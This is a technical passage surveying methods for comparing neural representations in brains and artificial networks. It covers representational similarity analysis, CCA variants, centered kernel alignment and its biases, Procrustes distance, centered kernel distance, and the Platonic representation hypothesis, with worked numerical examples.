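The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists is 0.65. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, gives 0.87. *Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) describes rank correlation as the most cautious choice, because it assumes only that a model can predict which distances are larger. Pearson correlation assumes more but can detect differences between models that rank correlation misses.

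The choice of distance can change which patterns count as similar. Much of the literature uses correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns across neurons or voxels. For example, three neurons might respond to one stimulus with 1, 2 and 3 spikes, to another with 2, 4 and 6, and to a third with 3, 2 and 1. The correlation distance is 0 between the first and second patterns, the minimum possible, and 2 between the first and third, the maximum. But the Euclidean distance from the first pattern is larger to the second (3.74) than to the third (2.83). The two measures disagree because correlation distance ignores how strongly the population responds overall, which Euclidean distance takes into account.

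The choice of distance measure changed the result when Ramírez and colleagues compared two hypotheses about a face-selective area of the human brain. One was that each neuron prefers a single view of a face, and the other was that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as the left and right profiles. The single-view hypothesis explained the data better with correlation distance, but both explained them equally well with Euclidean distance.

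Random errors push two measured patterns apart more often than together, so distances from noisy data are too large on average. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte recommend measuring the difference between two patterns separately in independent parts of the data and multiplying the results. The errors then tend to cancel, and two stimuli that evoke the same response have an expected distance of zero. Researchers can then test a model's prediction that two stimuli do not differ. Pearson and rank correlation both ignore this zero point, since neither changes if every distance grows by the same amount.

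### What the matrix keeps

*The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) describes the RDM as a summary that leaves out the roles of individual neurons but preserves information about how well the stimuli can be told apart. According to Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, the RDM omits which neuron does what, where in the area it lies, and whether few or many neurons carry a piece of information. They regard this as an advantage or a disadvantage depending on the level of description the researcher wants.

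Their mathematical argument also shows how close RSA is to the encoding models of the last section. Let U be the response matrix without noise, and let P be its number of columns. The second moment of the activity is

G = UUᵀ / P

Each entry of G multiplies two stimuli's patterns together, unit by unit, and averages the products. In the example, the entry for the horse with itself is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and the entry for the horse with the key is (−1 − 1)/2 = −1. The squared distance between stimuli i and k, divided by P, follows directly:

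d²(i, k) / P = G(i, i) − 2G(i, k) + G(k, k)

For the horse and the key, this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which is the squared distance, 8, divided by the number of units, 2. Correlation distance also depends only on G once the researcher has subtracted each pattern's average.

Ridge regression also tests a hypothesis about G. It assumes that the weights follow a bell curve, which implies that, for a table of features M, G should be proportional to MMᵀ. Rotating the features leaves MMᵀ unchanged, which is why replacing two units with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, gave exactly the same ridge predictions.

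Regression without a penalty tests for a weaker kind of equivalence. It can halve the weight on unit A to offset the doubled activation, so it treats the two systems in the table of pairs as equivalent even though their RDMs differ. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte simulated fMRI experiments in which they knew which model had generated the data. Regression without a penalty picked the right model no better than chance once every model had enough features to fit any pattern of responses. With the penalty, extra features made the choice more accurate. RSA performed almost as well as the best possible test when it accounted for differences in noise between distances and for related errors in distances that share a stimulus.

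A good RSA score and a good ridge score on the same data are therefore not fully independent evidence that a model is right. An encoding model gives a prediction for each voxel, which researchers can map across the brain, while an RDM shows directly which stimuli evoke similar responses in a neural population.

The second moment determines how easily a decoder can recover any feature of the stimuli, but only if the noise is Gaussian and the decoder can draw on the whole population. A real neuron may receive input from only part of the population. In the worked example, a neuron connected to unit A alone could separate animals from artifacts before the rotation but not after it, yet the RDM would stay the same. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte add that a pattern of activity counts as a representation only if other brain areas use it, which neither method can establish by observation.

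### Artificial networks that name colors

Comparing distances is an older idea than RSA and came partly from a philosophical dispute. Paul Churchland had proposed that the meaning of a network's activity pattern depends on where the pattern lies relative to the network's other patterns. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could say when two networks with different units shared the same meanings. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) answered that the units do not have to match, because researchers can correlate the distances between patterns in one network with those in the other.

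Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample consisted of light measurements at 12 wavelengths, which they converted into several formats, as if for species with different eyes. For each format, they trained five networks from different random starting weights. Each network had three units between its input and output, and they compared the activations of these units.

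The distances correlated at more than 0.87 among networks that received the same input format, and at more than 0.8 across three of the formats. Some of that agreement was already present in the inputs, since two of the three formats had almost perfectly correlated distances before training. The third, which used binary digits, correlated with them at only about 0.6, so in that case training brought the networks closer together. Networks that received a fourth format, which numbered the samples in order, agreed less well with the others.

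In a 2000 paper, Laakso and Cottrell again compared networks with different input formats and different numbers of units. Kieval (2022) notes in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks* that their procedure is almost exactly that of RSA, and that the paper introducing RSA to neuroscience cites them as an inspiration.

### Monkeys and people looking at the same pictures

In the study that did most to show what RSA could do, Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the ventral visual stream, in monkeys and humans. They used 92 photographs of isolated objects, including faces, bodies, animals, fruit and tools. The monkey data were spike counts from 674 neurons, recorded one at a time in two animals. The human data came from fMRI of four people. In each person, they selected 316 voxels because these had responded strongly to pictures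 in separate scans. Each dataset yields a 92-by-92 RDM.

The two RDMs, both computed with correlation distance, correlated at 0.49. In both species the patterns formed an animate cluster and an inanimate cluster, with smaller clusters for faces and bodies within the animate one. The analysis was not given these categories. The species differed most on two images, an eggplant and the back of a human head, which were also the only two that the human participants called ambiguous.

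A shared division into animate and inanimate could produce a correlation by itself, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues also looked within each category. The distances correlated at 0.51 among animate images and 0.20 among inanimate ones, so the match between species extended to finer distinctions. They found no reliable correlation among the 12 human faces (−0.05) or the 12 animal faces (0.12). This may be because the sets are small, or because each species is better at telling its own kind apart.

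For comparison with the 0.49, the RDM of early visual cortex in humans correlated with that of human IT at 0.38, although the clusters that dominate IT are almost absent from the earlier area. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest that objects with similar shapes evoke similar patterns in both areas. Two areas can thus correlate substantially while organizing the same pictures quite differently, so the matching clusters are better evidence of a common code than the overall correlation is.

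The clusters depend partly on which voxels the researcher includes. They were clear with 100 voxels and faded when the analysis included thousands. Kieval observes that leaving out weakly responsive voxels treats them as noise, which is a reasonable but unproven assumption.

### Matching matrices from different features

Two systems that respond to different properties can have the same RDM if those properties happen to occur together in the stimuli. For example, one system might detect only texture and output 1 for fur and −1 for metal, while another detects only shape and outputs 1 for animal shapes and −1 for anything else. Both systems output 1, 1, −1 and −1 for the horse, mouse, car and key, so their RDMs are identical and correlate perfectly.

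If we add a bronze statue of a horse, the texture system groups it with the car and the key, while the shape system groups it with the horse and the mouse. The correlation between the RDMs, now calculated over the ten pairs of five stimuli, falls from 1 to 0.17, even though neither system has changed.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call the false match a "mimic effect" and the dependence on the choice of stimuli a "modulation effect". They first demonstrated both with two mathematical systems whose workings they knew completely. In one system, the similarity of two stimuli depended on the distance between their features, and in the other it depended only on the angle between them as seen from the origin. The systems' similarity matrices were highly correlated for a set of birds and bicycles,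 in which distance and angle varied together, but only weakly correlated for a set of dogs and airplanes, in which they did not.

They then found the same effects in comparisons using existing recordings from monkey and human cortex. They argue that accidental matches are likely in practice, because standard image sets consist of categories whose members share many properties. Testing on held-out data may not help, since the same properties usually go together in the held-out images. They object to inferring similar mechanisms from similar RDMs, an inference they find in several influential comparisons of deep networks with the visual cortex. They acknowledge that many researchers use "similar representations" only as shorthand for similar distances.

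The argument implies that a match is stronger evidence when the stimuli separate the properties that could have produced it, not that any particular match is accidental. Martin and colleagues separated visual from conceptual similarity in a 2018 study that Kieval describes. For example, a hairdryer looks like a gun but is conceptually closer to a hairbrush. The researchers checked that their measures of the two kinds of similarity were not significantly correlated across the objects they used. This let them show that activity in the perirhinal cortex, an area near the hippocampus, reflected both kinds.

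### Different matrices from equivalent codes

RSA can also go wrong in the opposite direction, because two networks can perform the same task equally well and still have different matrices. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that this can happen when the stimuli have a symmetry, as directions around a circle do if all are equally common and none is special.

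Their simplest case has four neurons whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The starting point is arbitrary, so the preferred directions could be 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, or 45, 135, 225 and 315. In either case, a later stage with weights suited to the arrangement can recover the direction of any stimulus perfectly.

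Suppose the experimenter tests directions of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. In the first arrangement, each stimulus drives exactly one neuron, at 1, and all pairs of stimuli are 1.41 apart. In the second, each stimulus drives two neurons at 0.71, and neighboring stimuli share one of them, so neighbors are 1 apart and opposite directions are still 1.41 apart. The first RDM suggests that the system treats all four directions as equally different, and the second suggests that it treats neighbors as more alike than opposites. This is consistent with the earlier example, where we rotated the patterns of activity themselves. Here we rotate the neurons' preferences around the circle of stimuli, which does not rotate the activity because each neuron's response is cut off at zero.

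The effect shrinks quickly as more neurons of the same tuning width cover the circle. The similarity between two neighboring stimuli, on a scale where identical patterns score 1, can vary by 0.5 with four neurons but by only about 0.1 with eight. Having more neurons does not guarantee a small effect, however. When Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained networks with 15 neurons, the neurons sometimes lined up along just four directions. A penalty on activity, which imitates the energy that spikes use, could silence all but four neurons.

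They also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce rotated versions of a single handwritten Japanese character. A network's performance had no clear relation to its starting angle, but the similarity between two networks, measured by centered kernel alignment (a related score), fell steeply as the difference between their starting angles grew, with a correlation of −0.91.

The result applies only when both the task and the stimuli have the symmetry. If an animal needs to treat upright objects differently from tilted ones, the starting angle matters and a difference in the RDM may reflect it. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth argue that a low score need not mean that two systems do different things. They do not argue against using RDMs.

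### From geometry to mechanism

A separate dispute is whether RSA can support claims about mechanism, and the choice of distance is central to it. A model explains object recognition mechanistically if its parts correspond to the parts of the brain that produce recognition. Correlation distance assumes that the overall strength of the response carries no information about the object, while Euclidean distance assumes that it does, so the two imply different hypotheses about what information later brain areas use. Nobody has settled which hypothesis is right for object recognition, and researchers seldom choose a distance on those grounds. A match between a network and IT therefore leaves open what kind of mechanism they share. The problem is worse with deep networks, because engineers build them with few biological constraints and the networks themselves do little to narrow the range of possible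 mechanisms.

This objection can be tested. If a distance measure captures what matters for recognition, networks it rates as similar should make similar mistakes on unusual images such as silhouettes. Changing the neural patterns and observing the effect on recognition would be a stronger test.

Kieval argues that RSA can help explain mechanisms, treating it as a form of idealized modelling. Scientists routinely use descriptions they know to be false or incomplete, such as frictionless planes, to bring out a pattern that the details would hide. Someone watching a computer play chess could in principle predict the next screen from the individual pixels, but would do far better by thinking about pieces and positions. Kieval considers an RDM a simplified description of this kind. If a network and a brain area group stimuli in the same way, that is evidence that both show the same "causal pattern",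 a regularity stable enough to support predictions even when the underlying details vary.

Kieval's main example is the 2014 study by Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, who compared 37 models with monkey and human IT. A deep network trained to categorize objects came closest to reproducing the clusters in IT, ahead of models designed to imitate the visual system. Kieval suggests that the demands of the task lead different systems to similar solutions. Once RSA has linked the network to the brain, researchers can alter the network and use the results to predict what would happen in the brain.

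This account explains why the choices in RSA need not be a defect, since every idealization reflects what the researcher wants to know. It is less convincing as a reply to Dujmović and colleagues. The texture and shape systems group the four original stimuli identically, but a prediction from one to the other would fail for the bronze horse. To infer from a model to a brain, a researcher must therefore also make the change in both and test whether they still agree.

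## Centered kernel alignment: comparing artificial networks with one another

Machine learning researchers who compare two artificial networks face the same matching problem as neuroscientists. If an engineer trains a network twice on the same photographs, starting from different random weights, both copies may classify equally well, but unit 17 in one may not correspond to any single unit in the other. A comparison therefore has to ignore some differences between two layers, and the measures below differ mainly in which differences they ignore.

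### Correlating directions instead of units

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) built on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a much older statistical method. Given two layers, CCA looks for a weighted sum of the units in each, chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the stimuli. It then looks for another such pair, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left.

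A layer with hundreds of units usually has many directions along which its activity hardly varies, and Raghu and colleagues regarded most of these as noise. Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first keeps only the directions needed to account for 99 percent of the variance in each layer. It then applies CCA to these and reports the average correlation.

Raghu and colleagues tried SVCCA on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In one layer with 512 units, the top 25 SVCCA directions alone gave nearly the same classification accuracy as the full layer. They also compared each layer at many points during training with its own final state. Layers near the input mostly settled first, which suggested that no longer updating them partway through training would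 save computation.

A plain average treats every direction as equally important. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many of the correlations went on changing well after a network's performance had leveled off, so the directions behind them probably contributed little to the task. They replaced the average with a weighted one. Let hᵢ be the list of values that direction i takes across the stimuli, and zⱼ the list of activations of unit j. The weight of direction i is proportional to

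Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|

where the brackets stand for multiplying two lists entry by entry and summing. Directions that account for more of the layer's activity therefore count for more. This is projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA).

Morcos and colleagues used it to compare networks that had learned the real CIFAR-10 labels with networks that had memorized randomly shuffled ones. In early layers, all the networks were about equally similar. In later layers, networks trained on real labels were more similar to one another than memorizing networks were, and memorizing networks differed from one another as much as they differed from networks trained on real labels. Wider networks also resembled one another more than narrow ones did. Across pairs of networks, the distance correlated with test accuracy at −0.96, and they suggested that the distance might predict accuracy without test data. But the networks in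 that comparison differed in width, and greater width could have improved both accuracy and similarity.

### Why tolerating every linear map fails

CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear map, meaning any remixing of a layer's units that another remixing could undo. Raghu and colleagues considered this an advantage. If the next layer multiplies the activations X by weights W, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the network's output unchanged, so it seems natural to call the two versions of the layer equivalent.

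Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this property becomes useless once a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli. Take two stimuli and two units. One network responds to a horse with (1, 0) and to a mouse with (0, 1). Another responds with (5, 2) and (1, 1). The linear map

A = [5 2; 1 1]

An invertible matrix turns the first pair of patterns exactly into the second. Such a matrix exists for almost any other pair of patterns too, so the measure has to treat nearly all two-unit networks as identical.

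The general proof follows the same idea. Let X and Y be the response matrices of two layers with p units each, for n stimuli, where p is at least n and the n patterns in each matrix are linearly independent. Adding p − n suitable rows to each gives square, invertible matrices X′ and Y′. The map A = X′⁻¹Y′ then turns X into Y, so any measure unchanged by this map must give X and Y the same score against any third layer. This matters in practice because some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has images.

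Kornblith and colleagues also had the deeper objection that a measure that is unchanged by every invertible linear map discards useful information about how strongly a layer varies along each direction. Training proceeds faster along directions in which the inputs vary more. Networks trained from different starting weights also end up with similar principal components, the directions along which activity varies most, at least for the largest ones. They proposed ignoring only uniform changes of scale and rotations and reflections of the activity, which include any reordering of the units.

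### From similarity tables to a score

Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), follows the logic of RSA in comparing relations between stimuli. Let X and Y be the response matrices of two layers for the same n stimuli, after subtracting each column's average. The table XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of response patterns in the first layer, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. To see how far the tables agree, multiply their corresponding entries and sum the products. A matrix identity gives this sum another form:

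sum of products = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

Here tr denotes the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The right-hand side is the sum of the squared dot products between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other. Agreement between the two tables of stimuli therefore equals agreement between the two sets of units, without any need to match individual units.

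Divided by (n − 1)², this sum is the simplest case of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues had introduced in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. HSIC grows with the size of the activations. Dividing it by the geometric mean of each layer's HSIC with itself removes this dependence and gives linear CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

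The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the activity doesn't change the score because XXᵀ stays the same, and neither does scaling all the activity uniformly, because the scale factor cancels between numerator and denominator. Stretching a single unit does change the score. The "kernel" in the name is the rule for measuring how similar two stimuli are. Other rules can replace the dot product, such as the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which has an adjustable width and emphasizes small distances more when that width is small. Kornblith and colleagues found little benefit from the RBF kernel in most experiments, and linear CKA, which uses the dot product, became the usual choice.

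Linear CKA has an exact relation to RSA when the distances are squared Euclidean. Subtracting row and column averages from an RDM of these distances until every row and column averages zero gives −2XXᵀ. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between two RDMs centered this way, whereas RSA with Pearson correlation subtracts only one overall average from each list of distances.

CKA can also be written as a weighted form of CCA. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the principal components of the two layers, each expressed as a list of values across the stimuli and scaled to length 1. Let λᵢ and μⱼ be the amounts of variance they account for. Then

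CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

CCA based on squared correlations sums the same terms ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² without the weights. CKA weights each match between two components by the product of their variances, so a few high-variance components can determine the score.

### A lost feature that hardly lowers the score

The horse, mouse, car and key from the RSA example show how strong this effect can be. Let X be the original two-unit layer, with columns (1, 1, −1, −1) for animal versus artifact and (1, −1, 1, −1) for large versus small. Layer Y is the same, except that its animal unit responds three times as strongly. Layer Z has only Y's animal unit, so it carries no information about size. The table gives the entries of XXᵀ, YYᵀ and ZZᵀ.

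| Pairs of stimuli | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stimulus with itself | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Horse and mouse; car and key | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Horse and car; mouse and key | 0 | −8 | −9 |
| Horse and key; mouse and car | −2 | −10 | −9 |

For X and Y, the dot products between matching units are 12 and 4, and those between different units are 0. This gives

CKA(X, Y) = (12² + 4²) / (√(4² + 4²) × √(36² + 4²)) = 160 / (5.66 × 36.22) = 0.78

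For Y and Z, the only nonzero dot product is 36:

CKA(Y, Z) = 36² / (36.22 × 36) = 0.99

A later layer could recover an object's size from either X or Y by using different weights, but not from Z. By CKA, however, Y is much closer to Z than to X. The animal unit accounts for 36/40, or 90 percent, of the variance in Y. Squaring the variances raises its share to 1,296/1,312, or almost 99 percent, so the size unit hardly affects the score.

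Other measures treat the three layers differently. CCA gives X and Y a score of 1 because a linear map turns one into the other. It also gives Y and Z a score of 1, because it averages only over Z's single direction. Linear regression from X explains all of the variance in Y, while regression from Z explains 90 percent. Regression therefore reveals the loss here, but only if the researcher predicts Y from Z, since Y predicts Z perfectly.

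### Finding the same layer in another network

Researchers need an independent reason to trust one measure over another. Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple check. If two networks have the same design and differ only in their starting weights, layer 5 of one should be most similar to layer 5 of the other. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each measure picked out the corresponding layer. Each network had nine layers besides the output layer, so guessing would succeed about 11 percent of the time.

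| Measure | Correct layer (percent) |
|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9 |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| HSIC, without normalization | 22.2 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |

CKA with an RBF kernel scored between 80.6 and 99.3 percent, depending on the kernel's width. CKA's lead over other measures did much to make it the standard, but the lead depended on the type of network. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the check with ten transformers trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers to match, and every measure did far better than chance. They took activations at four points within each sublayer, and at three of them CCA with squared correlations did better than linear CKA, by as much as 95.2 to 73.6 percent.

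Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to diagnose a convolutional network that became less accurate when it was made eight times as deep. They found that more than half of the deeper network's layers closely resembled its last one. To verify this, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. The classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the remaining layers added almost nothing.

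### Testing the measures against behavior

A measure that passes the layer check is stable when only the starting weights differ, but it may still miss differences that matter. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) asked that a measure be both stable and sensitive to those differences. They worked mostly with BERT, a family of language models, and added a classical measure that had received little attention, the orthogonal Procrustes distance. To compute it, a researcher rotates one layer's patterns to fit the other's as closely as possible, then adds up the squared differences that remain.

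PWCCA was too sensitive to differences in starting weights. It put layer 7 of one BERT model further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of the same model. CKA did not have this problem, but it barely responded to a loss of information. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from a model's last layer, smallest first, and trained a linear decoder to classify sentences as positive or negative from what was left. They called a change detectable once the measured distance exceeded the distance between two models with different starting weights.

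With CKA, they had to delete 97 percent of the components before the change became detectable, and by then the decoder's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 percent, where guessing gives 50. With Procrustes, they had to delete about 85 percent, which lowered accuracy to 70 percent, and with PWCCA about 55 percent, which lowered it to 75. The loss of the size unit in layer Z is a small example of the same effect.

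Ding and colleagues then asked more generally whether a greater measured distance goes with a greater difference in behavior. They took the most accurate model or layer in a collection as the reference and correlated the others' distances from it with their gaps in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for some of their language tests.

| What differs between the networks | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
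|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and layer | Decoding of sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Starting weights and deleted components | Decoding of sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed in final training | Sentences built to defeat a shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random seeds in both stages of training | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Random seeds in both stages of training | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

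Procrustes was the most consistent, though CKA or PWCCA did slightly better in several rows. The last two rows are discouraging for all three measures, because models that scored as similar could still behave quite differently on unusual sentences.

Procrustes distance only reduces the problem in the worked example. With each layer scaled to the same total size, the squared Procrustes distance is 0.21 between X and Y and 0.10 between Y and Z, compared with 0.22 and 0.006 for 1 − CKA. The loss of a feature now makes a noticeable difference, but Z is still closer to Y than X is.

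### Moving a few points

CKA can also fall sharply when little of importance has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some of a layer's patterns stay in place and all the others move a distance c in one direction. Let ρ be the fraction that stay. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the altered layer approaches

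[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × (‖m‖² / q) × √d

where m is the average of the patterns that stay, q is the average squared length of all the patterns, and d estimates how many dimensions the activity effectively occupies. If only one pattern x moves, the limit becomes

[1 / (n − 1)] × (‖x‖² / q) × √d

With 10,000 images, an effective dimensionality of 25 and a pattern of typical length, this is 5/9,999, or about 0.0005. Two layers that respond identically to 9,999 images out of 10,000 can therefore have a CKA near zero, because the distant point dominates one of the similarity tables.

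Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They used its responses to 10,000 images to find the boundaries that best separated the ten classes, then moved the responses for one class away from the others without crossing any boundary. CKA between the original and altered responses soon fell to almost zero, though the same linear classifier could still label more than 90 percent of the images correctly from either set. Moving the response to a single image had the same effect, but it had to be moved much farther.

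They also found high scores where one might expect low ones. The early layers of a normally trained network had fairly high CKA with those of a network that had memorized random labels, and even with those of an untrained network, although the filters looked very different and decoders trained on these layers performed differently. In another experiment, they trained networks to produce almost any chosen pattern of CKA scores between layers with little loss of accuracy.

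Some of this criticism depends on what a researcher wants to measure. CKA measures geometry, and moving a class far away does change the geometry, so the low score is misleading only as evidence about what a linear classifier can do with the layer. Davari and colleagues recommended using several measures side by side, not abandoning CKA, and noted that the troublesome changes need not arise in every application. But such changes do occur without being deliberately introduced. According to Davari and colleagues, Nguyen and others had reported blocks of highly similar layers in very wide or deep networks, and later traced the blocks to a few dominant images.

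One proposed fix uses only the order of the distances between points, so an outlier counts as far away no matter how far it is. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) compares a set of activations with a copy in which 2 percent of the points are disturbed. As the disturbance grows, CKA and two measures based on nearest neighbors drop to nearly zero. The maximum distortion of the ordinal measures depends only on the proportion of outliers. However, these measures discard information about how large the distances are.

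### Small samples and the search for an unbiased score

A more basic problem is that CKA can be high even for layers that have nothing in common. Every stimulus is similar to itself, so the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ hold large positive numbers for any two networks. The other entries outweigh the diagonal when there are many stimuli, but not when there are few stimuli and many units.

The size of the error is easy to estimate for random activations. If two layers each have d independent random units and are compared on n stimuli, their expected CKA is roughly d/(n + d), although the layers are unrelated. This is 0.09 with 1,000 units per layer and 10,000 stimuli, 0.5 with 1,000 of each, and 0.9 with 9,000 units per layer and 1,000 stimuli.

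Testing whether a score is stable will not reveal this error, because repeated samples of the same size share the same upward bias. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), one of the studies that tested stability, repeatedly drew subsets of images and recomputed the scores. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images for every pair of models, while a version with a narrow RBF kernel still varied slightly more with 30,000. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) is one of several works to propose a debiased version of CKA.

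Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that no correction can remove the bias completely. An unbiased estimator is one that gives the right answer on average over repeated samples, and none exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance. One does exist for the square of a related quantity, the centered kernel distance (CKD). Instead of dividing one HSIC by others, CKD combines them by addition and subtraction:

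CKD² = HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y) − 2 × HSIC(X, Y)

Each HSIC here is an average over pairs of stimuli and pairs of units. The bias comes from pairing a stimulus or a unit with itself, and the estimator of Xiong and colleagues excludes those pairs.

They also derived a bound on the estimator's variance. For M stimuli and recordings of N neurons from each system, the main term is proportional to 1/M + 2/N. This term does not depend on how many dimensions the stimuli have, so it is no larger for natural photographs than for simple patterns. With 10,000 images and 100 neurons per system, the sum is 0.0201. Using ten times as many images would reduce it only to 0.02001, while recording twice as many neurons would reduce it to 0.0101. Xiong and colleagues recommend roughly equal numbers of stimuli and neurons where recording costs allow. Their tests on convolutional networks and on recordings from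 monkey visual cortex agreed with the theory.

Real neurons' responses to the same stimulus also vary from one presentation to the next. If this noise is independent between neurons, a single presentation of each stimulus still gives an unbiased estimate. If neurons share some of their noise, as they often do, two presentations are enough, provided the researcher only multiplies responses from different presentations.

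CKD depends on the scale of the activity, a drawback that CKA was designed to avoid. Calculated directly from the four stimuli, without the correction for sampling, CKD² is 16 between X and Y and 20.5 between Y and Z. This order seems sensible, but it depends on Z having only one unit, because the formula averages over each layer's units. Adding a second unit to Z that never responds would reduce the CKD² between Y and Z to 0.25, while their CKA would stay at 0.99. Xiong and colleagues chose CKD because its errors can be analyzed exactly, and they do not present it as a better measure overall.

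### Do large models converge?

These corrections matter most for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 and named after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. According to the hypothesis, networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even between models of images and models of text, because all of them approach the same statistical model of the world. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores rose as the models being compared got larger.

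*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways in which model size alone can raise such scores. Larger models have wider layers, and with a fixed number of stimuli the score expected by chance rises with width, as in the random example above. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try all pairs and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best score for the larger models tends to be higher by chance alone.

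Their remedy works with any similarity measure. The researcher shuffles the rows of one response matrix, so that one network's response to a horse is paired with the other's response to a key, and recomputes the score. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores to expect when no real correspondence exists. Raw scores below a cutoff, set at a high percentile of the shuffled scores, become 0, and the rest are rescaled so that a perfect score is still 1. For example, if the cutoff is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 under linear rescaling. When the reported figure is the best match over all pairs of layers, the researcher also takes the best match in every shuffle.

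After this calibration, the trend toward convergence largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry such as CKA. Significant agreement between image and text models remained for measures that compare only which stimuli are nearest neighbors. Layer width affects these measures much less. In two unrelated layers, the lists of each stimulus's 10 nearest neighbors among 1,000 stimuli overlap by about 1 percent on average, however wide the layers are. The distances to nearest neighbors did not converge. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other but not on how near they are.

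Shuffling removes agreement due to chance, but it cannot show why two networks agree. It would not remove the mimic effects that Dujmović and colleagues described for RSA, which can affect neighbors as much as distances.

### Similar activity in different circuits

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers can use CKA to examine whether two circuits with different parts process their inputs in similar ways. They run both circuits on the same inputs and compare the activations as two response matrices. The result is relevant to the common inference that circuits made of different connections must be different mechanisms.

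Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested that inference by comparing the structure, function and internal representations of circuits. In their copying task, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They sorted the vocabulary into four bands by how often each word fragment occurs in the training data, and added a fifth condition that sampled fragments according to their frequency. To find the circuits, they used an algorithm that removes the connections with the least effect on the model's output. They ran it three times per condition in each of five Pythia language models, which yielded 75 circuits.

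The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare fragments were consistently larger. But connections found in only one band also improved performance in the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands was enough to recover at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs within one band gave different circuits that did the same job. A researcher who compared only the connections might have missed these similarities and concluded that the model handles rare and common fragments by different means.

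A high CKA score between two such circuits would fit this picture but could not establish it, since layers Y and Z score 0.99 even though one of them lacks a feature. Bayat Makou and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by swapping internal activity between runs with fragments from different frequency bands, which showed that the activity was interchangeable. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they also tested small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Removing components had already shown that the two rules relied on different parts of these models, and the circuits differed in both structure and function. They did not compare individual features inside a component across frequency bands, so rare and common fragments might still differ at that level.

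## Brain-Score and the choice of a fair comparison

CKA and RSA compare two systems without fitting one to the other. Brain-Score, the public leaderboard from DiCarlo's laboratory, mainly uses fitted maps. It grew out of an attempt to model inferior temporal cortex (IT), the late visual area where responses to objects formed matching clusters in monkeys and humans.

### Networks that recognize objects better

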